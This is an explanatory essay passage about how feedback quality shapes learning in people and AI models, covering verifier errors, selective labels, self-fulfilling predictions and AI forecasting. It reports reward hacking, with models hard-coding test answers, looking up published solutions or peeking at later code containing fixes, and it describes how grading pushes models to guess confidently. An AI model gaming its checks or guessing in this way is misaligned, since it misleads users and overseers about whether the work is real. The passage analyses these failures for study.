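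Whether a task has a verifier also depends on whether developers will pay for one. Developers started with mathematics and programming because verifiers for them were cheap or already existed. Companies have since built working copies of office software and websites, with tasks such as making a table of revenue by region in a spreadsheet or finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat on a rental site. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost around $300,000. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such training environments over the following year.

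The set of tasks with a verifier is growing, so predictions that treat it as fixed will go out of date. But accurate feedback is harder to buy for some tasks than for others. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the copied websites were too buggy to be useful. Voters are much harder for a program to imitate faithfully than websites are.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers make mistakes, and the effect depends much more on the kind of mistake than on how many there are.

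Take a problem on which half of the model's attempts are correct, so that a pass has a standardised score of +1 and a failure −1. Now suppose that the verifier reverses its verdict at random with probability *e*. A correct attempt gets +1 with probability 1 − *e* and −1 with probability *e*, so its average score is:

(1 − *e*) − *e* = 1 − 2*e*

An incorrect attempt's average reward is as far below zero as a correct attempt's is above it. If the verifier errs 10% of the time, the model gets 80% of the original signal. At 40% it gets 20%, and at 50% it gets none because the verdict is random.

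More attempts can make up for a weaker signal. Random noise in an average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of attempts, so a verifier with error rate *e* increases the number needed by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2*e*)². This factor is about 1.6 when the verifier errs 10% of the time and 25 when it errs 40% of the time.

An unpredictable task has the same effect as a verifier that errs at random. A hiring manager whose results are misleading two times in five needs about 25 times as many hires to learn as much as someone with perfect feedback, which is probably more than one career allows. A machine with access to thousands of firms' records might not run out of cases, which is one way AI could do better than people at a noisy task even if the task doesn't change.

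Extra attempts don't correct a mistake that the verifier makes every time. For example, a model might be trained to write code that sorts lists of numbers, with tests that always use the same three lists. A program that stores the three answers will pass. If two of eight attempts sort the lists, one stores the answers and the rest fail, all three passing attempts get +1.29. If storing the answers also works more reliably than writing a proper sorting program, further training will make the model do it more and more often.

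Developers call this reward hacking. The people who spoke to Barber and Denain consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of a training task. For example, models had searched for published solutions or looked at later versions of a project's code that contained the fix. One founder said that finding the loopholes in a task takes many rounds of revision. Reward hacking remained a top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

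People are just as vulnerable to systematic error. The doctor who spread typhoid while predicting it got plenty of feedback, and every new case made him more confident. Psychologists would call his environment wicked and engineers would say he had a bad reward, but both would mean that he adapted to the feedback instead of to what it should measure.

### Near-perfect feedback in mathematics

Feedback in mathematics is about as close to error-free as in any subject. Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a program can check every step. If a proof passes, the statement follows from the accepted rules, regardless of luck or opinion. In this sense mathematics is a fully predictable task, unlike predicting children's school grades, for which flawless scoring by a program produced little skill.

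djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the headline news in mid-2025 was AI systems winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In the few months before December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

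*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines a batch of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 major open problems to a model and published papers on 372 of them, counting 63% of those as fully solved and 27% as solved in special cases. A typical result took about three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

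Even here the feedback was incomplete. Only 42% of the results came with a full Lean certificate. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for research mathematics. A certificate also covers only the statement that someone typed into Lean. If that statement differs slightly from the original problem, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong theorem every time, and more attempts can't fix this systematic error. Keeping the statement short reduces the risk. For example, the release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of a strip where mathematicians had never ruled them out. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch.

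Leech and colleagues found that most of the results in OpenAI's release were general proofs and only 21% were counterexamples. If ease of checking alone decided what AI could do, most of the results should have been counterexamples, which are often much easier to check than long general proofs. A claim about all numbers, for example, can be refuted with one number that breaks it.

The mathematics record is strong evidence that models can become superhuman where a task is fully determined and the feedback is nearly perfect. It can't show that they become superhuman *only* there, which is the claim of verifier dependence. A certificate for a finished proof doesn't reveal how much of the model's skill came from training against a proof checker, reading mathematics or training on other tasks. A verifier can reject bad attempts, but something else has to produce good ones. The model produced nothing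 publishable on more than 90% of the problems in OpenAI's test, even though correctness was just as well defined for those problems.

### How people and machines use feedback

People generally need far fewer attempts than machines do, though the difference is one of degree. A child can learn to tell cats from dogs without thousands of examples. Mastering chess takes a person an estimated 10,000 hours, enough time for far fewer games than a program can play against itself. The companies that Barber and Denain describe may have a model try a single problem 64 or 128 times, and by one estimate, training costs about $2,400 in computing per task. Machines learn inefficiently, but companies can afford the extra attempts as long as each one is cheap.

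A model can attempt a problem 64 times with no memory of its other attempts, so comparing them is a fair experiment. People can't start fresh in this way. Someone who tries a puzzle again remembers the first try, and a patient who has been through one course of therapy has been changed by it. The computer setting is what gives the model a fresh start, so a model that counsels real patients gets one try with each of them, as a human therapist does.

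Models also differ in kind from human learners because every copy of a model can have what one learned in training, and this advantage applies outside simulators too. The neonatal nurses could pass on their skill at spotting infections only after researchers had interviewed them and turned the answers into a course. A model deployed in a thousand clinics could in principle learn from all of them together, if its developers could collect the outcomes and were allowed to use them.

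Delay does less damage to a machine's records than to a person's memory. After a year, a manager may not recall exactly what made a candidate seem promising, and knowing how the hire turned out can alter the recollection, while a stored transcript stays the same. But the result takes just as long to arrive for a machine, and running more attempts at once doesn't shorten the wait. Because training improves a model in rounds that each build on the one before, a long delay can cancel most of the machine's advantage in number of attempts. A thousand rounds take less than 17 hours if each result arrives in a minute, but a thousand years if each takes a year.

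It is also hard to tell which step led to the result. The training method above gives every word of an attempt the same score, including those in mistakes the model later corrected. The method works because useless steps appear in both passing and failing attempts, so their scores cancel out over many attempts, while useful steps appear more often in passing ones.

The number of attempts this takes depends on how much the step matters. Suppose half the attempts include a certain step, and 60% of those pass, compared with 40% of the rest. If passes score +1 and failures −1, the step's average score is +0.2. It takes about 100 attempts with the step for that average to be two standard errors above zero, which is enough to distinguish it from noise. If the step raises the pass rate by only one percentage point, from 49.5% to 50.5%, its average score is 0.01 and the same test takes about 40,000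 attempts with the step. Long tasks are full of decisions that each matter only a little, and nobody gets 40,000 attempts at a campaign or a negotiation.

People need fewer cases because they reason about causes. A fire commander whose crew loses a building may conclude that his one mistake was sending water to the wrong floor, instead of only becoming less inclined to repeat everything he did that day. This is much quicker than averaging over thousands of fires, but it is only as good as his understanding of fire. The therapists presumably had explanations for their failures too, but their results didn't improve.

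This difference is between two methods of learning, and machines can use both. A model can reread its failed attempt, write down what seems to have gone wrong and try again. A proof checker can report the line at which a proof breaks down, which is far more informative than reporting only that the proof failed. After a failed negotiation, the model would have to work out for itself what went wrong, as people do, and could be wrong in the same ways.

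### Confidence

Feedback also teaches people how far to trust their own judgment, and people who learn nothing else from it can fail to learn this too. Kahneman coined the term "illusion of validity" for unjustified confidence like the confidence he had felt when assessing officer candidates. Kahneman and Klein explain that people often base their confidence on how consistent the information is rather than on its quality. Several weak pieces of evidence that point the same way can feel very convincing, particularly if they repeat the same information.

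One of their examples is Julie, a university student about to graduate, who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people quickly think of one about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only weakly related to university grades. If the correlation were 0.3 and Julie's reading put her in the top 2% of children, the best guess would place her only a little above the 70th percentile of graduates. The intuitive answer feels right because it matches the story, and it feels no different from a nurse's well-founded sense that a baby is ill.

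Therapists show the same gap between confidence and results. Goldberg and colleagues contrast their findings with a 20-year study of more than 4,000 therapists in several countries, most of whom felt they were developing professionally throughout their careers. Those with at least 15 years in practice were more likely than their juniors to feel that their work was effective. The two studies covered different therapists, so some of the veterans may really have improved. But other research has found that therapists tend to overestimate their effectiveness and often fail to recognise patients who are doing badly.

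Professionals are usually good at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated" expertise and think it is the norm. A financial analyst may be good at judging how well a company's products will sell yet unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced, even though both judgments draw on much of the same information. The analyst gets fairly clear feedback on short-term judgments, which builds confidence. Feedback on long-term judgments comes late and is easy to explain away, so it doesn't reduce that confidence.

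Some professionals seem to know where their skill ends. According to Kahneman and Klein, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to give opinions outside their competence. Their fields have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. They also know who is better qualified, which makes it easier to decline.

Perfectly accurate feedback can still teach language models to guess when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. On average, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that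 sometimes declines to answer.

The same thing happens in training if the verifier only marks answers right or wrong. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question it can't answer. Two attempts are "I don't know" and six are guesses, one of which happens to be right. The right guess gets +2.65 and every other attempt gets −0.38. The six guesses average +0.13, which is higher than the −0.38 for "I don't know", so training makes the model more likely to guess even though the verifier made no errors.

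Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model in advance how many. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. More generally, a deduction of *t* / (1 − *t*) points sets this threshold at *t*.

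## When past experience misleads

Even prompt, accurate and plentiful feedback can teach the wrong lesson, because the cases someone learns from may differ from those they later have to judge. In their 2015 framework, Hogarth and colleagues classify these differences by comparing the learning setting, where people gather experience, with the target setting, where they use it.

### Six ways the settings can match

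Their example is a personnel manager who uses a test to predict how well applicants would do a job. The framework is about people, but each of its six cases has a rough counterpart in machine learning:

| How the settings compare | Environment | What happens to the manager | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | Kind | Test scores predict performance perfectly | A game whose rules are the same in training and in play |
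| They match apart from random error | Kind | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Random mistakes in the training data |
| Some cases are missing from the learning setting | Wicked | Only applicants who score above 10 get the job, so nobody sees how the others would have done | Outcomes recorded only for people someone selected |
| Some cases no longer occur in the target setting | Wicked | The best candidates stop applying, and the manager doesn't notice | A change in the population after training |
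| The settings overlap only in part | Wicked | New hires get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which raises their performance | Predictions that alter the outcomes they predict |
| They have nothing in common | Wicked | The manager goes by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | A model that relies on a coincidence in its training data |

Random error can harm predictions more than a systematic mismatch does. A manager with complete records may predict performance less well when it depends mostly on luck than a manager who has seen only the high scorers in a job where luck matters less. More experience reduces random error, but it doesn't supply the cases the second manager never sees.

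Suppose test scores correlate at 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and the firm hires only the top-scoring tenth. If both measures follow a bell curve, the correlation among those hired is only about 0.23, because differences in performance between people with similar scores come mainly from other factors. A manager who has seen 20 hires could easily observe anything from −0.2 to 0.6. After 10,000 hires, the manager would know precisely that the correlation among hires is 0.23, and might drop a test that sorts applicants well.

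Hogarth and colleagues think people usually assume that the setting where they learned something matches the setting where they apply it. Even someone who knows that cases are missing from their experience may not know how to correct for them.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The cases missing from experience are often failures. Investment companies close their worst funds, so the past returns of the surviving funds overstate what investors overall earned, an error called survivorship bias. Selection bias is the broader problem of generalising from an unrepresentative subset, as when journalists look for the causes of success by studying only successful companies. Sometimes only part of an outcome is missing. A manager can see when an employee misses a target, but seldom sees how much more the employee could have done on a day they met it.

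Machine-learning researchers call their version the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that developers may want to know how likely any defendant is to return, but the model they train learns that likelihood among defendants whom a judge thought safe to release.

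Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those fail to return. If the judge had released everyone, the failure rate could have been anywhere from 14% to 44%, because no one knows how many of the 30 detained defendants would have returned. A million cases in the same proportions would leave that range just as wide.

Analysts can narrow the gap in outcome data by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files. That assumption is risky if the judge noticed something that isn't in the file, such as a threat made in court. For such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges of possible results instead of single figures.

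Differences between judges partly solve this problem. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Say the lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 and the strict judge 70. An analyst can have a model pick out the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, then compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70, since the court already knows how all these people behaved. Lakkaraju and colleagues used a method of this kind, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that algorithms outperformed some of the judges. The comparison doesn't show how the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained would have behaved.

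Neither people nor machines can learn from an outcome that never happened. But a judge sees mainly the results of their own decisions, while a model can learn from a whole court's records, including those of people whom a stricter judge would not have released.

### Changed populations and flawed rewards

Developers normally check a model on examples held back from training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its data, but the held-back examples come from the same population as the training data. *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) distinguishes this test from prediction for a new population, as when one hospital uses a model developed at another. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, much as the manager's test can have an excellent record with last year's applicants.

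Researchers call this kind of change distribution shift, and it poses the same problem for people and machines. Some shifts are easy to detect. If the best candidates stop applying, the average test score falls, and a computer can flag the drop before anyone knows how the new hires turn out. If the applicants look the same but the job has changed, people can detect the shift only from the outcomes. Change doesn't always make an environment wicked. Hogarth and colleagues point out that people can learn regular changes, such as the seasons, from experience.

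Reward hacking is another mismatch between settings. The program that stored the answers for three test lists would fail on any other list. A teacher who drills pupils on past exam papers may similarly get results that are poor evidence of whether the pupils can use the subject.

More practice can make this mismatch worse. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a loophole, a person who tries 500 times has about a 5% chance of finding it, while a model that makes 100,000 attempts almost certainly will. The problem has the same structure as the teacher's, but the machine searches for flaws far more thoroughly.

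Scores can mislead even when nobody exploits anything. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that medical records can contain systematic mistakes, such as when doctors underdiagnose a disease. A model that fits those records perfectly will underdiagnose it too.

### The typhoid doctor

A flawed test records successes that never happened. The typhoid doctor's successes were real, but he had caused them.

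The medical writer Lewis Thomas told of a physician at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was known for recognising typhoid in its early stages. The physician believed that the tongue's appearance revealed the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before predicting typhoid, and his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next.

Suppose a doctor predicts that 20 patients will fall ill. Four would have fallen ill anyway, and he infects the other 16 by examining them. All 20 forecasts come true, but only 4 would have if he had not touched the patients. Examining 1,000 such patients would not reveal his mistake, because every forecast would still come true.

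The doctor has never seen what happens to a suspected patient he doesn't infect. If he washed his hands before examining three of them, and each had a 20% chance of falling ill anyway, the chance that all three would fall ill is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. This small experiment could therefore reveal a mistake that a lifetime of ordinary practice would not, though he would still have to connect the healthy patient with his clean hands.

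Coma after cardiac arrest is a modern example, with far more careful doctors. If they expect a patient never to recover, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies whether or not the forecast was right, so nobody can learn from a wrong one, as *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out. Many of these patients would have died anyway, and the forecast changed only how they died, but *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that even these forecasts are an obstacle to learning.

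Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate the size of the problem. Of 2,391 comatose patients in one centre's registry, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support or as their organs failed. Working in small groups, 38 experts reviewed these deaths and judged what would have happened if treatment had continued. In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, and in 16% all the experts reviewing the case did. In 14% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 10% or more. These estimates are opinions from people who knew that the patient had died and whose experience probably came partly from hospitals that withdraw life support.

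Patients whose doctors kept treating them provide better evidence. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 68 were dead or severely disabled. A single warning sign sometimes wrongly predicted a poor outcome, but nobody with two or more in the first two weeks had a good outcome.

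That suggests the standard forecasts are mostly sound and not mainly self-fulfilling. But only 33 patients did well, and even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 9%.

### Stable predictions

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In their example, a bank that thinks an applicant may default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

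In their notation, θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model's predictions, and ℓ for the size of its errors. A model θ* is performatively stable if:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with cases Z drawn from D(θ*)

No other model would predict better on the data that the stable model helped to create. Retraining the stable model on those data produces the same model again.

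One of their examples, about a biased coin, also works with a lender. Suppose 70% of shaky firms and 30% of sound firms would fail if nobody made forecasts. The lender charges more to firms it expects to fail and less to the others. This changes the actual failure rate, which rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50% and falls by 2 for every 10 points below.

A model trained on the old data gives shaky firms a 70% chance of failure. Once the lender acts on that forecast, 74% fail. Retraining raises the forecast to 74%, after which 74.8% fail. With further retraining, the forecast and the failure rate soon agree at 75%, although the lender's reaction to the forecast caused 5 of those 75 points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a model as stable when the data it induces cannot refute its optimality, and the typhoid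 doctor's belief about tongues was stable in this sense.

A model that exaggerated the difference between shaky and sound firms would be more accurate than the stable one. If it forecast failure rates of 83% for shaky firms and 17% for sound ones, the real rates would be about 77% and 23%. But the forecasts would push outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict, so the average squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error on the data that its own predictions produce. The shaky firms would be worse off under the optimal model than under the stable one, so neither "stable" nor "optimal" means that the predictions do any good.

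A stable model can also be the worst available. In a hypothetical bookshop, customers' interest in poetry is 0.75 times the length of the poetry shelf in metres, and profit is shelf length times interest, minus half the square of the shelf length. With one metre of shelf, interest is 0.75 and profit is 0.25. If interest stayed at 0.75, the best length would be 0.75 metres, so the owner shortens the shelf to that length. Interest then falls to 0.56, the owner cuts again, and the shelf shrinks towards zero. Each cut is the right response to the latest figures, but having no shelf is the least profitable choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) uses an example with this mathematical form to prove that a stable model can have the largest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, including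 a limit on how strongly the predictions affect the data.

Doctors and models face the same problem here, but a widely used model's mistakes can be harder to detect. Comparison with patients at other hospitals could have exposed the typhoid doctor's mistake. If every hospital acts on the same model, there may be no unaffected patients left to compare. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, but acknowledges that this would leave the model with less to learn from.

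### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals often judge a prediction model by how well it ranks patients. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that patient deaths can raise this score.

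In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with the better outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the people it would have helped.

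Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. Under the old policy, 100 of the 200 patients survive and the model's AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, only 80 survive, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because the model predicted worse survival for patients with fast tumours, and without treatment they do even worse.

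A useful model can look as if it is failing. Suppose a model labels 100 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk, and without treatment 30 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would have heart attacks. The hospital gives the high-risk group a drug that cuts heart attacks in that group from 30 to 12. As a result, the model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.53, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model.

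Checking calibration as well would reveal that something had changed, since the radiotherapy model would still predict 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. It wouldn't show whether the change was good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that stays perfectly calibrated after a hospital starts using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either treatment hasn't changed, or it has changed only for patients whose outcomes don't depend on it.

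Their proofs, which they supplement with simulations, cover a simple situation with one yes-or-no feature and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. So the work shows that this kind of harm can go unnoticed, but not how often that happens in hospitals.

### The hot stove effect

Wrong beliefs can also last because people stop testing them. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March described the same pattern in organisations. In the example Hogarth and colleagues take from them, managers abandon a new process after an early bad result and never try it again.

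Suppose a firm's old supplier delivers on time 70% of the time, and a new one would do so 80% of the time. A manager tries the new supplier and drops it as soon as its on-time rate falls below 70%. One late delivery among the first three is enough to cause this, so the manager has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of rejecting the better supplier within three deliveries. If a lucky start leads a manager to overrate a supplier, later deliveries correct the mistake, but a manager who underrates a supplier stops ordering and so gets no more deliveries to correct it.

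A model that learns by trial and reward has the same difficulty. If an approach fails early on, the model becomes less likely to choose it and may stop using it before enough attempts have shown its value. The usual remedy is to keep some randomness in the model's choices. This does little harm in a simulator, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to decide who is eligible for ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model predicts that certain stem-cell transplant patients have less than a 10% chance of survival, so the hospital stops offering them ECMO. If the technology later improved enough to save many of them, the hospital would not find out, because it would no longer be giving them the treatment.

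### Whether simple rules cope better with change

Gigerenzer argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. He calls this the stable-world principle. If he is right, people might keep an advantage wherever conditions change unexpectedly, presumably including much of politics and business.

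His main evidence is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the share of doctor visits due to flu from Google searches. Its engineers started with 50 million search terms, chose 45 variables, and trained the system on data from 2003 to 2007. It learned that flu peaks in winter. When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, its estimates were too low for months. The engineers expanded it to about 160 variables, and from August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google shut it down in 2015.

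In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google's system with a simple rule that this week's flu figure will equal last week's. According to Gigerenzer, the rule's average error from 2007 to 2015 was 9%, compared with 20% for Google's system, and the rule did better every year.

The result is striking, but it compares two algorithms, and no human forecaster took part. A computer can copy last week's number as easily as a person can, and Gigerenzer presents this rule as a psychological insight to build into machines.

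The two algorithms also used different information. Castle replies in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* that Katsikopoulos and colleagues confuse simplicity with adaptability. The rule adapts because it starts from the latest figure, which a complex model could also use. Official flu figures appear one to two weeks late, so a forecaster who needed an estimate immediately might not have had last week's figure.

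Later tests that Gigerenzer describes support the simple last-week rule more than this objection might suggest. In one, none of several machine-learning models beat the rule when forecasting one or two weeks ahead, though a neural network did best at three or four weeks. In another, while COVID-19 was disrupting the normal spread of flu, the most accurate model was exponential smoothing, a simple average that gives recent weeks the most weight. None of the more complex models consistently beat the last-week rule. Extra complexity can make forecasts less accurate when conditions change, at least over short periods.

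Another of Gigerenzer's examples counts against a human advantage. Researchers used a machine to fit a simple rule for predicting which defendants would fail to appear in court, based only on age and the number of previous failures to appear. On 165,000 cases, the rule did as well as complex models that used 64 features, and better than professional judges. The size of its advantage over the judges is uncertain because of the selective labels problem: the comparison has to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

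People may be better at knowing when to trust recent events. In a thought experiment Gigerenzer uses, a parent knows of a dozen children hurt falling from trees and only one hurt in the river. Yesterday a neighbour's child was eaten by a crocodile in the river. A sensible parent ignores the old statistics and keeps the children out of the water. But a car buyer who hears that a neighbour's Volvo has broken down should stick with the old reliability statistics.

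Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge about crocodiles and cars. A rule that always copies the latest figure doesn't contain that knowledge, and neither did Google Flu Trends. The flu comparison doesn't test whether people use such knowledge better than a machine that also has it.

### Creating the missing comparison

In principle, the remedy for most of these problems is to observe what happens when someone acts differently. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares average patient outcomes between the two groups. In the invented radiotherapy example, survival would be 50% without the model and 40% with it. Regardless of the model's accuracy, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 385 patients in each group, and somewhat more if patients of the same clinician tend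 to have similar results.

A trial's result can go out of date if patients or treatments change. Continuing to try other options guards against relying on an outdated result. A firm could send one order in ten to the supplier it currently likes less, and a lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. Some of those loans would go bad, but the lender would find out whether its approval rule is still right.

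This is often easier for a company that runs a model than for a person. The company can have the model choose at random in 1% of cases and record which ones, while a manager who tries to act at random will probably still favour the candidates who seem promising. But someone has to be willing to accept the harm or losses the experiment may cause. No hospital would choose at random which comatose patients to take off life support, and a judge can't release a dangerous defendant to get better data. In such cases researchers have to rely on differences that already exist, such as some judges being more lenient than others or some hospitals continuing treatment for longer.

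## Forecasters and the feedback they get

A hospital can run a trial to get a missing comparison, but nobody can rerun an election. Forecasters can instead write questions whose answers will eventually be known. One such question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. By that date anyone could look up the answer, and a computer could score every probability people had given in January.

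Forecasters can check their answers to a question with clear terms and a set date, but they have to wait for the outcome. The score reflects only the final number, so a forecaster who was wrong doesn't learn which step of the reasoning failed.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (f − o)²

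Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of questions. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, uses rain as an example. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. Over one wet day and one dry day, that forecaster would average 0.41, while one who said 60% on both days would average 0.26.

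Honesty is the best policy under this rule. If the true chance of an event is p, the expected score is:

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is irreducible error. For an event with a 70% chance, it is 0.21, so a forecaster who says 70% should expect a score of 0.21. A forecaster who says either 50% or 90% should expect 0.25.

A single outcome is very weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose every question has a 70% chance of resolving yes, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The worse forecaster gets the better score whenever the answer is no, which happens three times in ten. The better forecaster's average lead reaches two standard errors after about 340 independent questions, which would take less than three years at ten short-term questions a month.

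Ten-year questions give feedback far more slowly. A forecaster who answers ten of them every year for 40 years will see 300 resolve before retiring, and none in the first decade. Those 300 results offer fewer than 300 separate lessons, because one war or recession can decide dozens of them. A forecaster who changed their method after a batch of results, then waited to see whether the change had helped, could do this only three times in a career.

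### Tetlock's experts

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) traces Philip Tetlock's interest in expert forecasting to the 1980s, when highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Their disagreement made him wonder what the word "expert" meant. He spent the next fifteen years or more collecting experts' long-range forecasts and checking them. In the results, published in 2005, the experts did no better than attentive newspaper readers.

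From this Kahneman and Klein inferred that long-term political forecasting is, "to a good approximation", a zero-validity environment.

I don't think the inference is safe.

The same article describes the feedback on long-term judgments as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Feedback that poor would stop experts from learning even if the world were fairly predictable. One would therefore expect experts to do no better than amateurs whether the cause was poor feedback or an unpredictable world.

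Later work by Tetlock and others separated the two explanations for short-term questions. The Good Judgment Project, which he ran with Barbara Mellers and others, recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. In 2014 the team reported that accuracy had improved through training in probability (such as starting from how often similar events have happened), working in teams, and putting the best performers of the first year together in elite groups. These top performers became known as "superforecasters". If their first-year records had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average. They stayed ahead, though working together may explain part of their lead.

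The tournament's results could not have happened in a zero-validity environment. But most of its questions resolved within about a year, so the results don't contradict Kahneman and Klein on long-term forecasting.

In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. The questions were about things that change slowly, which gave the experts a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Knowledge evidently improves forecasts on some political questions even over decades, so a single conclusion about all political forecasting would be too simple.

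### Machines catch up

The main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. Half its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as share prices and conflict records. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Their time horizons run from a week to ten years, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, though the short ones resolve first.

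In 2024 expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on ForecastBench. Lu found the same in 2025 with questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135, good by the standards of ordinary human crowds but significantly worse than that of a group of experts. By January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and projected a tie for November (*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*).

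Parity likely came sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. A test of the hypothesis that it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and the p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute notes that a high p-value shows only that the data can't rule out a tie, and adds that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

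Its human baseline is also old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The machines answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

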